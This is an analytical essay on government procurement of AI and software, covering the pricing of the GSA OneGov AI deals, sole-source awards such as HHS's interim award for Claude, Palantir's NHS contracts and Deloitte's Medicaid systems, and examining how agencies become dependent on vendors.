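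Anthropic first extended its introductory offer by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). GSA had announced the price as $1 per agency but later listed it as $1 per user, also a nominal price. On 27 October, Anthropic moved to a 40% discount on tokens, again with no minimum. Google has changed only the end date. It extended its $0.47 offer in September and again in November, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

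### What agencies may pay under usage pricing

The old price of $191 per user is a better comparison than $1, because any real price is an enormous increase over $1. At half price, an agency would spend $191 a year per employee if the average employee used $382 worth of tokens a year at list prices, or about $32 a month. Someone who asks for a few summaries a week will probably use much less, while a programmer who runs agents all day may use far more.

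Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees, of whom 900 use $5 of tokens each a month at list prices and 100 use $200 each. (These amounts are invented.) Their usage totals $24,500 a month, so with the 50% discount the agency pays $147,000 a year, less than the $191,000 it would have paid under the old subscription. But the 100 heavy users account for more than four-fifths of the bill. Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*, reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as basic chatbot queries. If the heavy users switch to agents and their consumption rises only fivefold, the agency's discounted bill rises to $627,000 a year.

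The research firm Gartner also expects agencies to struggle to predict their costs because vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits.

A higher bill would not by itself mean that vendors had gained bargaining power, since agents may be doing more work. The price of the same work matters more, and it could still rise under the new agreements. GSA describes OpenAI's offer as "stable, discounted pricing", but the terms it has published fix the percentage discount, not the list price. If the list price of a token rose from 10 cents to 15, an agency with a 50% discount would pay 7.5 cents instead of 5. The most-favoured clause would not prevent this if OpenAI raised its price for everyone.

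### Three rival vendors at renewal

The renewals went better for the government than Tillipman's warning suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic ended the giveaway, as expected, but they still offered large discounts and required no commitment. An agency that disliked the new terms could order Gemini for 47 cents, and a vendor facing that competition can't add an agency's whole cost of switching to its price. The change to usage pricing is also poor evidence that the companies were exploiting the government in particular, since Wilkinson reports that private customers have been facing the same change.

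A 50% discount may not be a competitive price. Large companies negotiate discounts too, and if they also get 50%, the government is only paying the going rate. Anthropic adopted OpenAI's pricing method seven weeks later with a somewhat smaller discount, so competition between the two did not lead to a lower second offer, at least as a percentage of their differing list prices. Google may be keeping its price low to win over its rivals' users before it starts charging too. The Gemini deal comes with 20% off Google's cloud services, so Google could also make its money from those.

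All three companies can afford to give a product away for a year, and smaller firms mostly can't. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, challenged the $1 deals in a protest to the Government Accountability Office on 15 August 2025 (Bell 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). Three large rivals are enough to give an agency a choice this year, but that choice is less assured at later renewals if the low prices keep new competitors out.

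Also, an agency that used its discounted first year to connect Claude or ChatGPT to its case files would have to connect Gemini to those files before it could switch.

Google's extension has created something close to an experiment. Agencies have paid for every ChatGPT token since October 2026 and every Claude token since November, while Gemini stays almost free until the end of February. If agencies move a lot of routine work to Gemini, their switching costs must be low. If they keep paying for ChatGPT and Claude, either their switching costs are high or they think those products are worth the money. Agencies that already have two or three assistants should find it easiest to move, so comparing them with agencies that have only one would help to separate these explanations.

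That comparison requires each agency's monthly token use and spending for each vendor, starting before October, and the prices that large private customers pay for the same models. The savings data that OpenAI must give GSA would not be enough to answer the question if OpenAI calculates savings from list prices. The usage data might be, particularly if GSA publishes them around the one-year review.

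### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In an earlier case, the free period ended several years ago. In 2021, after Russian hackers stole data from several US agencies in the SolarWinds attack, President Biden asked technology companies to help protect the government. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also offered agencies its advanced security products free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. ProPublica investigated the offer and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

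Many federal employees then had a G3 licence. The free products belonged to the G5 licence, which had a retail price nearly 60% higher. Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell the upgrade, but officials balked at the cost because they already bought similar security tools from other companies. Former Microsoft employees said the company expected agencies to keep the upgrade once the consultants had installed it and trained the staff. A Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying.

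According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too.

Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products that G5 made redundant. Karan Sondhi, who used to be one of those salespeople, said that an upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more. He now works for Trellix, a rival security company, so he has an interest in the story. Executives at Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal work. In a follow-up article, ProPublica described a $5.2 million order that the Defense Department's IT agency gave directly to Microsoft in 2024. The agency justified the order by saying that changing providers would take more time,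 effort and money.

Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, told ProPublica that the prices were transparent, that agencies were free to use other vendors and that Microsoft had no guarantee they would buy anything. In his view, customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors, and its chief information officer at the time, John Sherman, denied any favouritism.

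Faehl's explanation is incomplete. Customers who had turned G5 down for years accepted it after a free trial, and former salespeople who worked on the offer say they expected switching costs to have that effect. But the SolarWinds attack had also changed what agencies thought they needed, and some would probably have bought better security anyway. ProPublica also doesn't report that Microsoft raised the price of G5 once agencies depended on it. Agencies could have looked up the higher price they later paid before the trial began. The case is therefore strong evidence that a free offer can win customers and push out rivals, but weaker evidence of hold-up.

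In an earlier giveaway, in 2021, Microsoft offered agencies a free year of a tool for investigating attacks, but few took it up. Sondhi said agencies don't use free software if installing it and retraining staff is too much trouble, which is why the later offer included consultants. By this reasoning, the help that comes with a cheap AI tool may create more dependence than the low price does. Anthropic's $1 deal included technical support to build Claude into agencies' work, and xAI's includes a team of engineers.

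ProPublica has since compared the OneGov prices with Microsoft's offer and warned agencies about free offers. The comparison is fair on entry price, but the markets differ. Microsoft already supplied the operating system and office software on which its security products ran, and it was the only company giving away a full set of upgrades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their offers within about two weeks of one another, so none of them could easily persuade an agency that it didn't need the others.

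Microsoft's current OneGov terms suggest that the government still has some bargaining power over G5. In August 2026 GSA listed a 25% discount on the G5 licence and 70% off the cost of stepping up from G3. If G3 costs 100 with no discount, G5 normally costs 160, and the step-up normally costs the difference, an agency that already has G5 pays 120 and one that steps up pays 118 in total. Agencies that already have G5 therefore pay about the same as those Microsoft is still trying to win. A vendor exploiting its locked-in customers would charge them noticeably more. The same agreement gives agencies Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, free for the first year.

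## Contracts awarded without competition

Competition among three AI developers limited what they could charge US agencies at the 2026 renewals. An agency that makes a sole-source award gives up that protection, because it negotiates with one vendor and may never learn what the others would have charged. Officials sometimes skip competition because they are in a hurry or already depend on the vendor, and the law makes some allowance for both. Sole-source awards are therefore not proof of capture, although critics often treat them that way.

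### When the law allows a sole-source award

US agencies must normally hold a full and open competition, in which any qualified vendor may bid, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation lists seven exceptions. An agency may go to a single vendor if only one responsible source exists and no other product would meet its needs. The Department of Health and Human Services repeats this exception in its own purchasing rules. An agency may also limit competition when delay would seriously harm the government. Officials must justify these exceptions in writing, and Congress has barred them from citing their own failure to plan ahead.

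For smaller purchases of commercial products, worth up to $7.5 million, the main competition rules don't apply and a written justification is enough, as HHS explained in G2Xchange's *Intent to Sole Source Tracking the Adoption and Use of Health IT* (2026), a notice on a contract-tracking site.

HHS used both of the main grounds in September 2025 to buy an AI tool that blacks out sensitive passages in government records before public release. In SamSearch's *HHS FREEDOM OF INFORMATION ACT (FOIA) REDACTION TOOL PILOT* (2025), the department argued that other tools were not accurate enough, failed its security requirements or weren't ready. It also said its backlog of requests left no time even for a limited competition. Sweetspot's *HHS Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Redaction Tool Pilot* gives the value as about $3.7 million and describes the technology as tailored to HHS data, so the vendor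 had an advantage over its rivals before the pilot began. Backlogs usually build up slowly, which makes the urgency harder to accept, although lawsuits over late responses can create real deadlines.

The National Institutes of Health, part of HHS, gave a weaker reason for restricting competition when buying an AI platform for medical images in February 2026. It said the platform was proprietary (SamSearch, 2026). Nearly every commercial AI product is proprietary, so if that were enough, agencies would rarely have to hold a competition for AI. The agency also needs to show that no other company's product could do the job.

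### How lock-in becomes a legal justification

Once an agency depends on a vendor, the claim that nobody else can do the work may become true. Under the US regulation, an agency awarding a follow-on contract for a major system or highly specialised equipment may treat the original vendor as the only source if switching would duplicate substantial costs that competition is unlikely to recover. This is close to the condition for staying with an incumbent in the two-period model.

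Agencies use similar reasoning for ordinary software. In May 2026, HHS gave a support contract for its purchasing system to a single reseller, Carahsoft, because a change could have disrupted operations or made systems incompatible, according to G2Xchange (2026). HHS also planned a six-month "bridge" contract for Amazon cloud services at the National Institutes of Health, and G2Xchange lists continuity of service as the reason. A bridge contract keeps a service running until a longer-term contract is ready. This is sensible, but an agency that keeps starting its competitions late can end up using one bridge contract after another.

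The UK's Procurement Act 2023 lets a public body buy an extension or partial replacement from its existing supplier without competition if a new supplier's product would be different or incompatible, and the difference would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The EU's 2014 procurement directive has a similar rule for additional supplies, normally limited to three years. Both laws also allow direct awards in an emergency, unless the public body caused the emergency or could have foreseen it.

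The EU is stricter about buyers that create their own dependence. An authority can't claim that only one supplier is available if a reasonable alternative exists or if it wrote its requirements too narrowly. The EU's Court of Justice went further in January 2025, in a case about the Czech tax authority. IBM had built the authority's computer system under a 1992 contract and held the rights to the source code. In 2016 the authority bought maintenance from IBM without a competition, because no other company could lawfully modify the code. The court ruled, under an earlier directive, that an authority can't rely on a supplier's exclusive rights if the authority is itself responsible for the exclusivity. National courts must consider both the original contract and what the authority did or failed to do afterwards.

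This ruling gives officials a reason to buy the rights they will need later, but it does less for an agency that has already failed to buy them. Even if a court declares the maintenance contract unlawful, the tax system still needs maintenance, and IBM may be the only company able to provide it.

### Prototypes and enterprise agreements

Some American AI contracts fall outside most of these rules. Congress lets the Defense Department and several other agencies sign "other transactions", which are agreements meant for research and prototypes. The Pentagon signed one worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, then signed agreements with the same ceiling with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

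Other transaction agreements attract companies that would refuse the usual paperwork, and they let officials judge a working prototype instead of a written bid. But if the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, officials can award that company the production contract, which may be many times larger, without another competition. A company that couldn't afford to compete for the prototype then can't bid on the production work, even though the revenue would have covered the cost of competing.

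Enterprise agreements also reduce competition, by bundling purchases that an organisation once made separately. GSA's OneGov deals loosely fit this pattern. *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that Ask Sage protested the $1 deals, and that its founder argued they circumvented competition requirements and would lead to lock-in. Ask Sage sells access to AI models from many companies, so direct government deals with the developers threaten its business, though that doesn't make its complaint wrong.

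The US Army's agreement with Palantir, announced in the summer of 2025, is much larger, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. It combined 75 contracts, 15 directly with Palantir and 60 related ones, such as those through resellers. The Army said buying in bulk would bring discounts, remove resellers' fees and get software to soldiers faster. It didn't promise to spend the full $10 billion, and other parts of the military may order under the agreement.

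As with OneGov, pooling contracts can help the buyer negotiate on price. Officials who negotiated 75 contracts separately may not have known what their colleagues were paying, while Palantir knew what it charged on each one.

The drawback is that rivals get fewer chances to compete. If each of the 75 contracts had lasted three years, about 25 would have come up for renewal each year, and at each renewal an official might have considered another company's product. Under the enterprise agreement, that official's easiest option is to place another order with Palantir. The Army can still buy elsewhere, but an official has to decide to do the extra work.

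Competition law helped Palantir challenge the Army's established suppliers less than a decade before the Army signed the $10 billion agreement. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 over plans to develop a new intelligence system, and a federal court agreed that the Army hadn't properly considered whether commercial products, such as Palantir's, could meet its needs. The size of the agreement shows that the Army expects to use a lot of Palantir software, but not that officials passed over better value because of Palantir's influence.

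### How common weak competition is

Denford and colleagues examined 1,743 federal AI contracts for Brookings and found that agencies used competitive procedures far more often than any other kind. These include competitions that exclude some bidders, such as those reserved for small businesses, which received about 34% of the contracts. Agencies still awarded a significant number without any competition. The researchers think officials probably believed only one firm had the capability they wanted, and see this as a sign of an immature market.

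That explanation fits a new product better than a renewal. If the market is just young, awards without competition should become rarer as more companies develop similar products, but if agencies are locked in, such awards may become more common as early contracts expire. Brookings combines contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, so its count can't show which is happening. A count of contracts also gives a $50,000 licence the same weight as a $50 million platform. Most of the potential value is in contracts under which the agency sets the price order by order, and knowing that such a contract was competed may reveal little about how much choice the agency has when it places an order.

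A 2023 report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found that the share of public purchasing procedures with only one bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. Direct awards, in which the authority didn't publish an invitation to bid, made up about 16% of procedures in 2021. These figures cover everything from roadworks to office supplies, and they end before governments began buying AI assistants in large numbers.

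Lock-in can leave a tender with only one bidder, even when the agency follows every competition rule. A rival that would have to beat the incumbent's price by more than the cost of switching may decide not to spend money on a bid it expects to lose. Such a tender isn't a sole-source award, because other companies could have taken part, so a fall in sole-source awards would not necessarily mean that vendors had lost power.

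### Why an agency may not want more bidders

In *Winning by Default* (2022), Karam Kang and Robert Miller asked why US federal contracts attract so few bids. They built a model in which an agency decides how much effort to spend finding vendors and then negotiates terms, and estimated it with data on information technology and telecommunications contracts. They found that extra bidders are worth less than one might expect, mainly because agencies can use contract terms to keep a single vendor's profit down and because the vendors for a given project tend to have similar costs.

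As a simplified example, suppose a vendor's cost for a project is equally likely to be anything between 90 and 110. An agency that knows nothing else and has only one vendor must offer 110 to be sure of a deal. With two vendors, it can lower the price until one drops out, which happens at 103.3 on average, so having the second vendor saves it an average of 6.7.

Now suppose the agency can design a contract that pays only the vendor's costs. It then pays 100 on average with one vendor and 96.7 with the cheaper of two, so the second vendor saves only 3.3. If finding and evaluating another vendor costs 5, the search is worthwhile in the first case but not in this one.

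| Vendors' possible costs | What the agency pays for | Price with one vendor | Price with two vendors | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | Enough to secure a deal | 110 | 103.3 | 6.7 |
| 90 to 110 | The vendor's actual cost | 100 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| 98 to 102 | Enough to secure a deal | 102 | 100.7 | 1.3 |
| 98 to 102 | The vendor's actual cost | 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 |

No real agency knows a vendor's costs this well. In Kang and Miller's model, the agency instead offers vendors a choice of contract terms. Low-cost and high-cost vendors choose different terms, so a vendor's choice partly reveals its costs.

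An official who invites only one bid may be spending public money sensibly, but the argument for doing so is weaker when a service already depends on its vendor. An agency buying something new can reject a bad offer and look elsewhere, which gives it some bargaining power. If rejecting the offer would stop a service that thousands of people use, the agency loses that power, and clever contract terms won't replace it. AI also makes the vendor's costs hard to judge, because they depend on computing prices and on models that may change several times during the contract.

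*Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995) modelled why federal agencies bought some mainframe computers without competition and held competitions for others. The value of the purchase and the extent of competition among vendors were important influences on the choice. An agency's long experience with its incumbent vendor, or its experience with IBM, also helped predict which procedure it used.

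The influence of value and competition suggests that officials were weighing costs and benefits, much as in Kang and Miller's model. The role of experience is harder to interpret. An office that knows its vendor well may have programs that run only on that vendor's machines, as many owners of IBM's 360 series did. It may trust the vendor's engineers, or its officials may like dealing with people they know. Any of these could lead to the same choice of procedure, but only some would harm the public. An award made without competition is therefore a reason to look for capture, but showing capture requires evidence about the officials' alternatives and motives.

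### The health department's award to Anthropic

HHS announced on 19 October 2026 that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without an open competition. The department called this a limited award to continue its services until it could hold a competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). It listed its needs as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls, and argued that only Claude could meet them because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

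This definition of the requirement rules out every other product. ChatGPT and Gemini can also chat, draft and summarise, but neither can continue a Claude deployment. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had warned about the $1 deals, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She questioned whether such general chatbot services could justify a sole-source award, and thought the department was trying to avoid switching. Neither HHS nor Anthropic responded to FedScoop's questions.

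HHS had alternatives to Claude. It had introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before it gave Claude to the whole workforce in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. It also began replacing Claude with Gemini in Elsa, a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that HHS was among the departments that confirmed in March 2026 that they were complying.

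This history makes capture an unlikely explanation for why HHS wanted to keep Claude. The administration was in a public fight with Anthropic, and HHS had promised to phase Claude out. A vendor with strong influence over the department's leadership would presumably have avoided that. More plausibly, employees had built Claude into their work, and officials didn't want to interrupt them when the introductory price expired on 31 October. Some may also have thought Claude was better than the alternatives.

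Anthropic had limited room to overcharge HHS, because eight days after the notice GSA announced a new discount on Claude for all agencies. HHS would have had little reason to accept a worse price, even if its staff had come to depend on Claude. HHS plans to hold a competition for an agreement with several vendors, from whom it could then order as needed. If it does so soon, rivals will have lost a few months of business to the interim award, but if it keeps extending the award, Tillipman's reading will look much stronger.

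### Palantir in England's health service

Palantir's work for the National Health Service (NHS) in England began as an emergency purchase. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the company agreed to provide its Foundry software for £1 so that officials could track cases, hospital beds and equipment. NHS England, which oversees the health service, kept the software and bought more of it, first without an open competition and later through one.

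| Start | Purpose | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Covid-19 data store | £1 | About three months |
| June 2020 | Extension | About £1 million | Four months |
| December 2020 | Longer contract for the software | £23.5 million | Two years |
| January 2023 | Extension | £11.5 million | Six months |
| June 2023 | Move to a new platform | About £25 million | One year |
| March 2024 | Federated Data Platform, after a competition | Up to £330 million | Up to seven years |

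The two-year contract cost just under £12 million a year, and the 2023 extension cost the equivalent of £23 million a year. Part of the increase paid for a larger service, because the NHS was by then using the software for more purposes, including work on waiting lists. The increase also resembles the two-period model's low entry price and higher renewal price. The emergency explains the £1 contract well enough, but by the time of the new contract in December 2020, officials had known about the pandemic for most of a year. The news site openDemocracy went to court over the new contract and dropped the case in 2021 after the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond Covid-19.

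The Federated Data Platform gives hospitals and planners a single view of data held in separate systems. Much of it is ordinary data software, though hospitals also use AI tools on it. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that critics have questioned whether the procurement was fair, while NHS England and Palantir maintain that it was competitive and that the contract includes safeguards against lock-in. Palantir entered the competition with more than three years of experience with NHS data, which could have both improved its bid and given it an advantage that no rival could match.

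NHS England's contract with Palantir committed it for three years from March 2024, with options to extend. A break clause allowed it to leave in March 2027 if it told Palantir by December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* that ministers were reviewing in June 2026 whether to use the clause. The same month, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology companies, including Palantir, in *Rewiring the state* (2026). Two parliamentary committees recommended ending the contract.

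The platform's benefits were also disputed. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reported that Palantir's hospital AI tool cut delays by up to 28% according to NHS figures, but that other findings showed no improvement. If the NHS figures are right, the health service might want to keep the software even if leaving were easy.

On 16 November 2026, health minister James Frith told Parliament that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. The government will begin buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid being locked into any one technology. He didn't say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir welcomed the decision and promised to invest more in Britain.

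Ministers had reportedly received a review which concluded that replacing Palantir within four months wasn't practical. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) argued that they didn't need to replace it that quickly. Writing for Foxglove, which campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS, he pointed out that the contract requires the company to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. On that reading, the government could have ended the contract in March 2027 and kept the service running until March 2029, the same end date as a two-year extension. An 18-month competition starting in January 2027 would have finished in the middle of 2028, leaving about eight months for the move.

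Foxglove's plan also had risks, because Palantir would have had less reason to improve a service it was about to lose, and hospitals might have hesitated to adopt new tools on it. But the review's conclusion is weak evidence that the NHS couldn't leave, because hardly any organisation could replace a national data platform in four months. The government had known the date of the break since it signed the contract, and would have had a real choice in 2026 if it had prepared an alternative earlier.

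Ministers overruled two committees in Palantir's favour, but they also set an end date and promised a competition based on open standards, which would make it easier for the NHS to choose another supplier. The decision therefore doesn't look like straightforward capture. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, called the new process a possible step forward but objected to two more years of payments.

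The timetable leaves little room for a change of vendor. An 18-month competition that starts in July 2027 will end around the start of 2029, less than three months before the extension runs out. One that starts in December 2027 will end after the extension has run out. Moving hospitals to a new platform would then depend on Palantir's support after the contract ends, or on another extension, which the original seven-year limit would allow until March 2031.

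## Dependence on the vendor's expertise

To replace a vendor, an agency needs people who understand the service well enough to say what the next vendor should build. An agency that has relied on a contractor for years may no longer employ such people. This problem goes beyond switching costs, because inviting more bids is little help if nobody at the agency can judge them.

Agencies tend to lose this knowledge gradually. Suppose a benefits agency employs ten engineers to maintain its claims software, then hires a vendor to build and run a replacement. With less to do, some of the engineers retire, and others find new jobs, one or two of them with the vendor. A few years later the legislature changes the benefit, and the agency has to specify what the software should now do. The vendor's employees are the people who know how the system works, so they help draft the specification, which may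 favour their own product even if they act honestly. The vendor then estimates that the change will take 20,000 hours. Nobody left at the agency can tell whether 10,000 would be enough, or judge the work afterwards. At the next renewal the agency therefore has no record of poor performance to use against the vendor, and it needs the vendor's advice even more.

An agency can interrupt this loop by keeping two or three engineers to review the vendor's work, or by paying an independent firm to do it. Buying expertise is often sensible, since an agency that replaces its logistics software once in 20 years would waste money by keeping a full team of specialists. Nobody knows how common the loop is. According to *Who's on first?*, a book chapter on contractors in government, evidence about their influence on policy is usually anecdotal. Its author had the impression that officials in some agencies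 make little attempt to keep control, while those in others resist.

### Technical staff at five US agencies

GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at GSA. Officials at all five said that limited access to experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made it harder to buy AI. Those responsible for the software that helps assess veterans' claims said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing among vendors. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency relies on experts to check that a vendor's system detects threats, and a shortage of them delayed its purchasing.

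Agencies have received some AI they didn't ask for, such as the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software. Officials can get new features faster this way, but if the contract has no terms about the AI, the agency may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable, with no agreed standard to hold the vendor to. The Pentagon had this difficulty with Project Maven, which it first funded without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables.

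Maven officials have since put more detailed requirements into follow-on contracts and formed teams that include software engineers and testers. They also gave small contracts to several AI vendors so they could test the products before buying more. An agency can therefore recover some of its ability to judge vendors, although few programmes have Maven's funding or priority.

Four of the agencies (all but Commerce, which GAO didn't assess on this point) were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. At FEMA, officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. The vendor therefore knew about a weakness in its product that other FEMA offices using the same contract might have been unaware of. FEMA has since retired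 the system.

These findings come from a sample of 13 purchases that doesn't represent the whole government. The auditors' method also made agreement among the five agencies more likely, because they selected the difficulties that most agencies mentioned and then checked them with the rest. And the interviews don't show that outsourcing caused the shortage. Private companies compete for the same people, and the government has dismissed some of its own. In early 2025 it fired about 40 people from the US Digital Service and closed 18F, a technology team within GSA, according to *As government outsources more IT, highly skilled in-house technologists are more essential* (2025). Both teams had advised agencies on how to build better systems at lower cost.

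### Mullins's argument and a failed Air Force system

Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, argues that outsourcing is the main cause of this dependence. She thinks the US government buys technology as if it were pencils or office furniture and treats its own role as unimportant. She traces this to the 1970s and 1980s, when faith in private markets grew. The Clinton administration later spread technology purchasing across the government and gave commercial vendors very favourable terms. In the same period, agencies began to buy enterprise systems, large software packages that run an organisation's core work. They needed teams of consultants to install these systems and found the systems hard to replace.

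Mullins adds that businesses have been more careful. She cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced IT. That is only a correlation, and well-run banks may outsource less because they find it easier to keep good engineers.

Her main example is the Expeditionary Combat Support System, with which the Air Force hoped to replace more than 420 ageing logistics systems. In 2004 it chose Oracle to supply the software and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) to fit everything together. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2012, after spending about $1 billion, and staff went back to the old systems. Finishing just a quarter of what the Air Force had wanted would have cost another $1 billion, according to the Centre for Public Impact. Mullins cites a review in which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises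 the Pentagon, blamed the failure above all on buyers who knew too little about the product.

*Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013), a Pentagon review, found that the Air Force never properly worked out how its logistics operated or how it wanted them to operate. The Air Force gave its contractor, CSC, the lead in developing the requirements, which Bliss calls the earliest and most consequential management failure. The Air Force had planned to buy commercial software and adapt its own procedures to fit. Without a clear description of those procedures, technical staff at both organizations found it easier to modify the software.

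The Air Force had signed a fixed-price contract, which works best when a buyer knows exactly what it wants. Each modification to this contract could reopen the price. Bliss found that CSC in effect recovered all its costs while the government had little idea how well the company was performing. One standard progress measure compares the budget for completed work with its actual cost. Early in the project, the two figures were identical in every period, so the measure was useless.

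Officials began collecting better data after they restructured the project in late 2010. By September 2011 they could see that it was still missing its targets, and the Air Force recommended cancelling it 14 months later. Bliss thinks the lack of earlier data delayed that decision, though he doesn't claim that better data would have saved the project.

Some of the evidence fits Mullins's argument less well. Five years into the project, CSC was still short of people with Oracle experience, so the missing expertise had not simply moved from the government to the vendor. The system was also about 28 times larger than any comparable one, measured by the number of connections to other software. The Institute for Defense Analyses thought it possible that nobody in the world knew what it would cost or how long it would take. More experts at the Air Force couldn't have given a reliable estimate either,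 though they might have refused to buy something so large all at once.

The Navy did better with a similar system. Bliss (2011), in *PARCA Root Cause Analysis for Enterprise Resource Planning Systems*, reports cost growth of 28% for the Navy and 73% for the Air Force, though the comparison is inexact because the Air Force figure starts from a rough early estimate. The Navy used contractors too, but it had run three pilot projects and learned from them how it wanted to work. Outsourcing alone therefore doesn't explain the Air Force's failure. Both cases fit a narrower version of Mullins's argument, that an agency can buy software successfully if it understands its own operations.

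An agency can lose that understanding without outsourcing anything. The Air Force project had six programme managers in eight years, according to GovWin's *Air Force Reveals Causes Behind ECSS's $1B Failure*, and each new manager had to learn how the project worked.

The case is good evidence that a buyer without expertise can waste a great deal of money, but weak evidence of lasting vendor power, because the government canceled the project and CSC lost the work.

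### Deloitte and the states' Medicaid systems

States can't abandon the computer systems that decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (KFF Health News, 2024) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has contracts for these systems in 25 states, worth at least $6 billion. About 53 million people have Medicaid in those states. Such software can apply fixed rules without any AI, but a state can depend on the vendor's knowledge as heavily as it would with an AI system.

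Michigan has given Deloitte contracts worth about $768 million since 2006, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. In 2010 the state auditor found that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge and skills that Michigan needed to run the system itself. As a result, the auditor said, the original contract had grown by $50 million from roughly $70 million. The state now says it is fully capable of running the system alone, but its latest contract with Deloitte, worth $197.4 million, lasts until 2030. Michigan may have signed it because it prefers to pay for work it could do itself, or because it has never tested whether it could.

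Michigan's oversight of vendors still has gaps. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *IT Contracting* (2026) lists insufficient oversight of vendor performance as its first finding. *Michigan lawmakers debate competing fixes after audit finds major gaps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at 276 contracts worth about $6.6 billion and found missing monitoring reports and contract managers who hadn't completed their training. The findings cover the state's IT contracts in general and don't single out Deloitte.

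Changes to the Deloitte systems can be expensive and slow. KFF Health News found these examples in state records, court testimony and officials' statements:

| State | Work | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Changes outside the contract's original scope | Maximum payment rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years |
| Georgia | 35 changes requested in 2023 | More than 104,000 hours |
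| Georgia | Correcting how much food aid the state took back from families | Nearly two years from discovery to the planned full correction |
| Florida | Rewriting notices that end people's coverage | 28,000 hours, then 12,000 for a smaller job |
| Kentucky | Removing a fault that blocked an online application | $522,455, with the first part finished after ten months |
| Texas | Temporary workarounds in use in 2023 | 45, one of them almost 14 years old |

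Deloitte replies that the states own the systems, decide how they operate and set the policies. Many changes follow new laws, and the company says it fixes its own defects without charging for a change request. Kenneth Smith, who leads its human services division, said some changes take only a day and that Deloitte often isn't the cause of delays. Tennessee's Medicaid agency also denies paying for vendor errors and attributes the higher ceiling to modernisation and new federal requirements.

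Much of the dispute is about what counts as a defect. In Florida, a state employee testified that the system had given new mothers two months of coverage instead of the 12 they were entitled to. A Deloitte manager said he didn't believe this was a defect, though the company had fixed it for free. He said a separate defect might have caused some mothers to lose their coverage. Kentucky called its own problem a limitation of the system and paid for the change. A state whose staff don't know the software well will struggle to argue that the vendor should do such work for free.

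Deloitte also learns from many states, while each state mostly sees its own system. Smith said a change in one state probably has nothing to do with another, because the systems are custom-made. But in its Michigan bid, Deloitte presented its work in 31 other states as an advantage, and it had built Tennessee's system partly from components of Georgia's. Smith's statement and the bid can both be true, since an engineer's experience may carry over even when the code doesn't. That experience also makes Deloitte better informed than any one state about how long a change should take.

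A 2025 federal law created another round of changes by requiring many Medicaid recipients to prove that they work. Williamson expected costly haggling over changes like these, which the original contract could not have covered. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports that vendors estimated the first changes in five states would cost at least $45.6 million. In Iowa, the consulting firm Accenture had estimated up to $7 million for the state's own work requirement. It estimated about $20.3 million for the federal law, though that law also required other changes.

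Federal officials said the vendors had promised discounts through 2028. In Vermont, the vendor Optum offered a discount on a separate module for checking work requirements, but state officials said using it would require an unnecessary move to a new system. Vermont stayed with its existing system, for which it had no explicit discount. This doesn't prove that the companies overcharged, but a state with a legal deadline and only one vendor that knows its software has little bargaining power.

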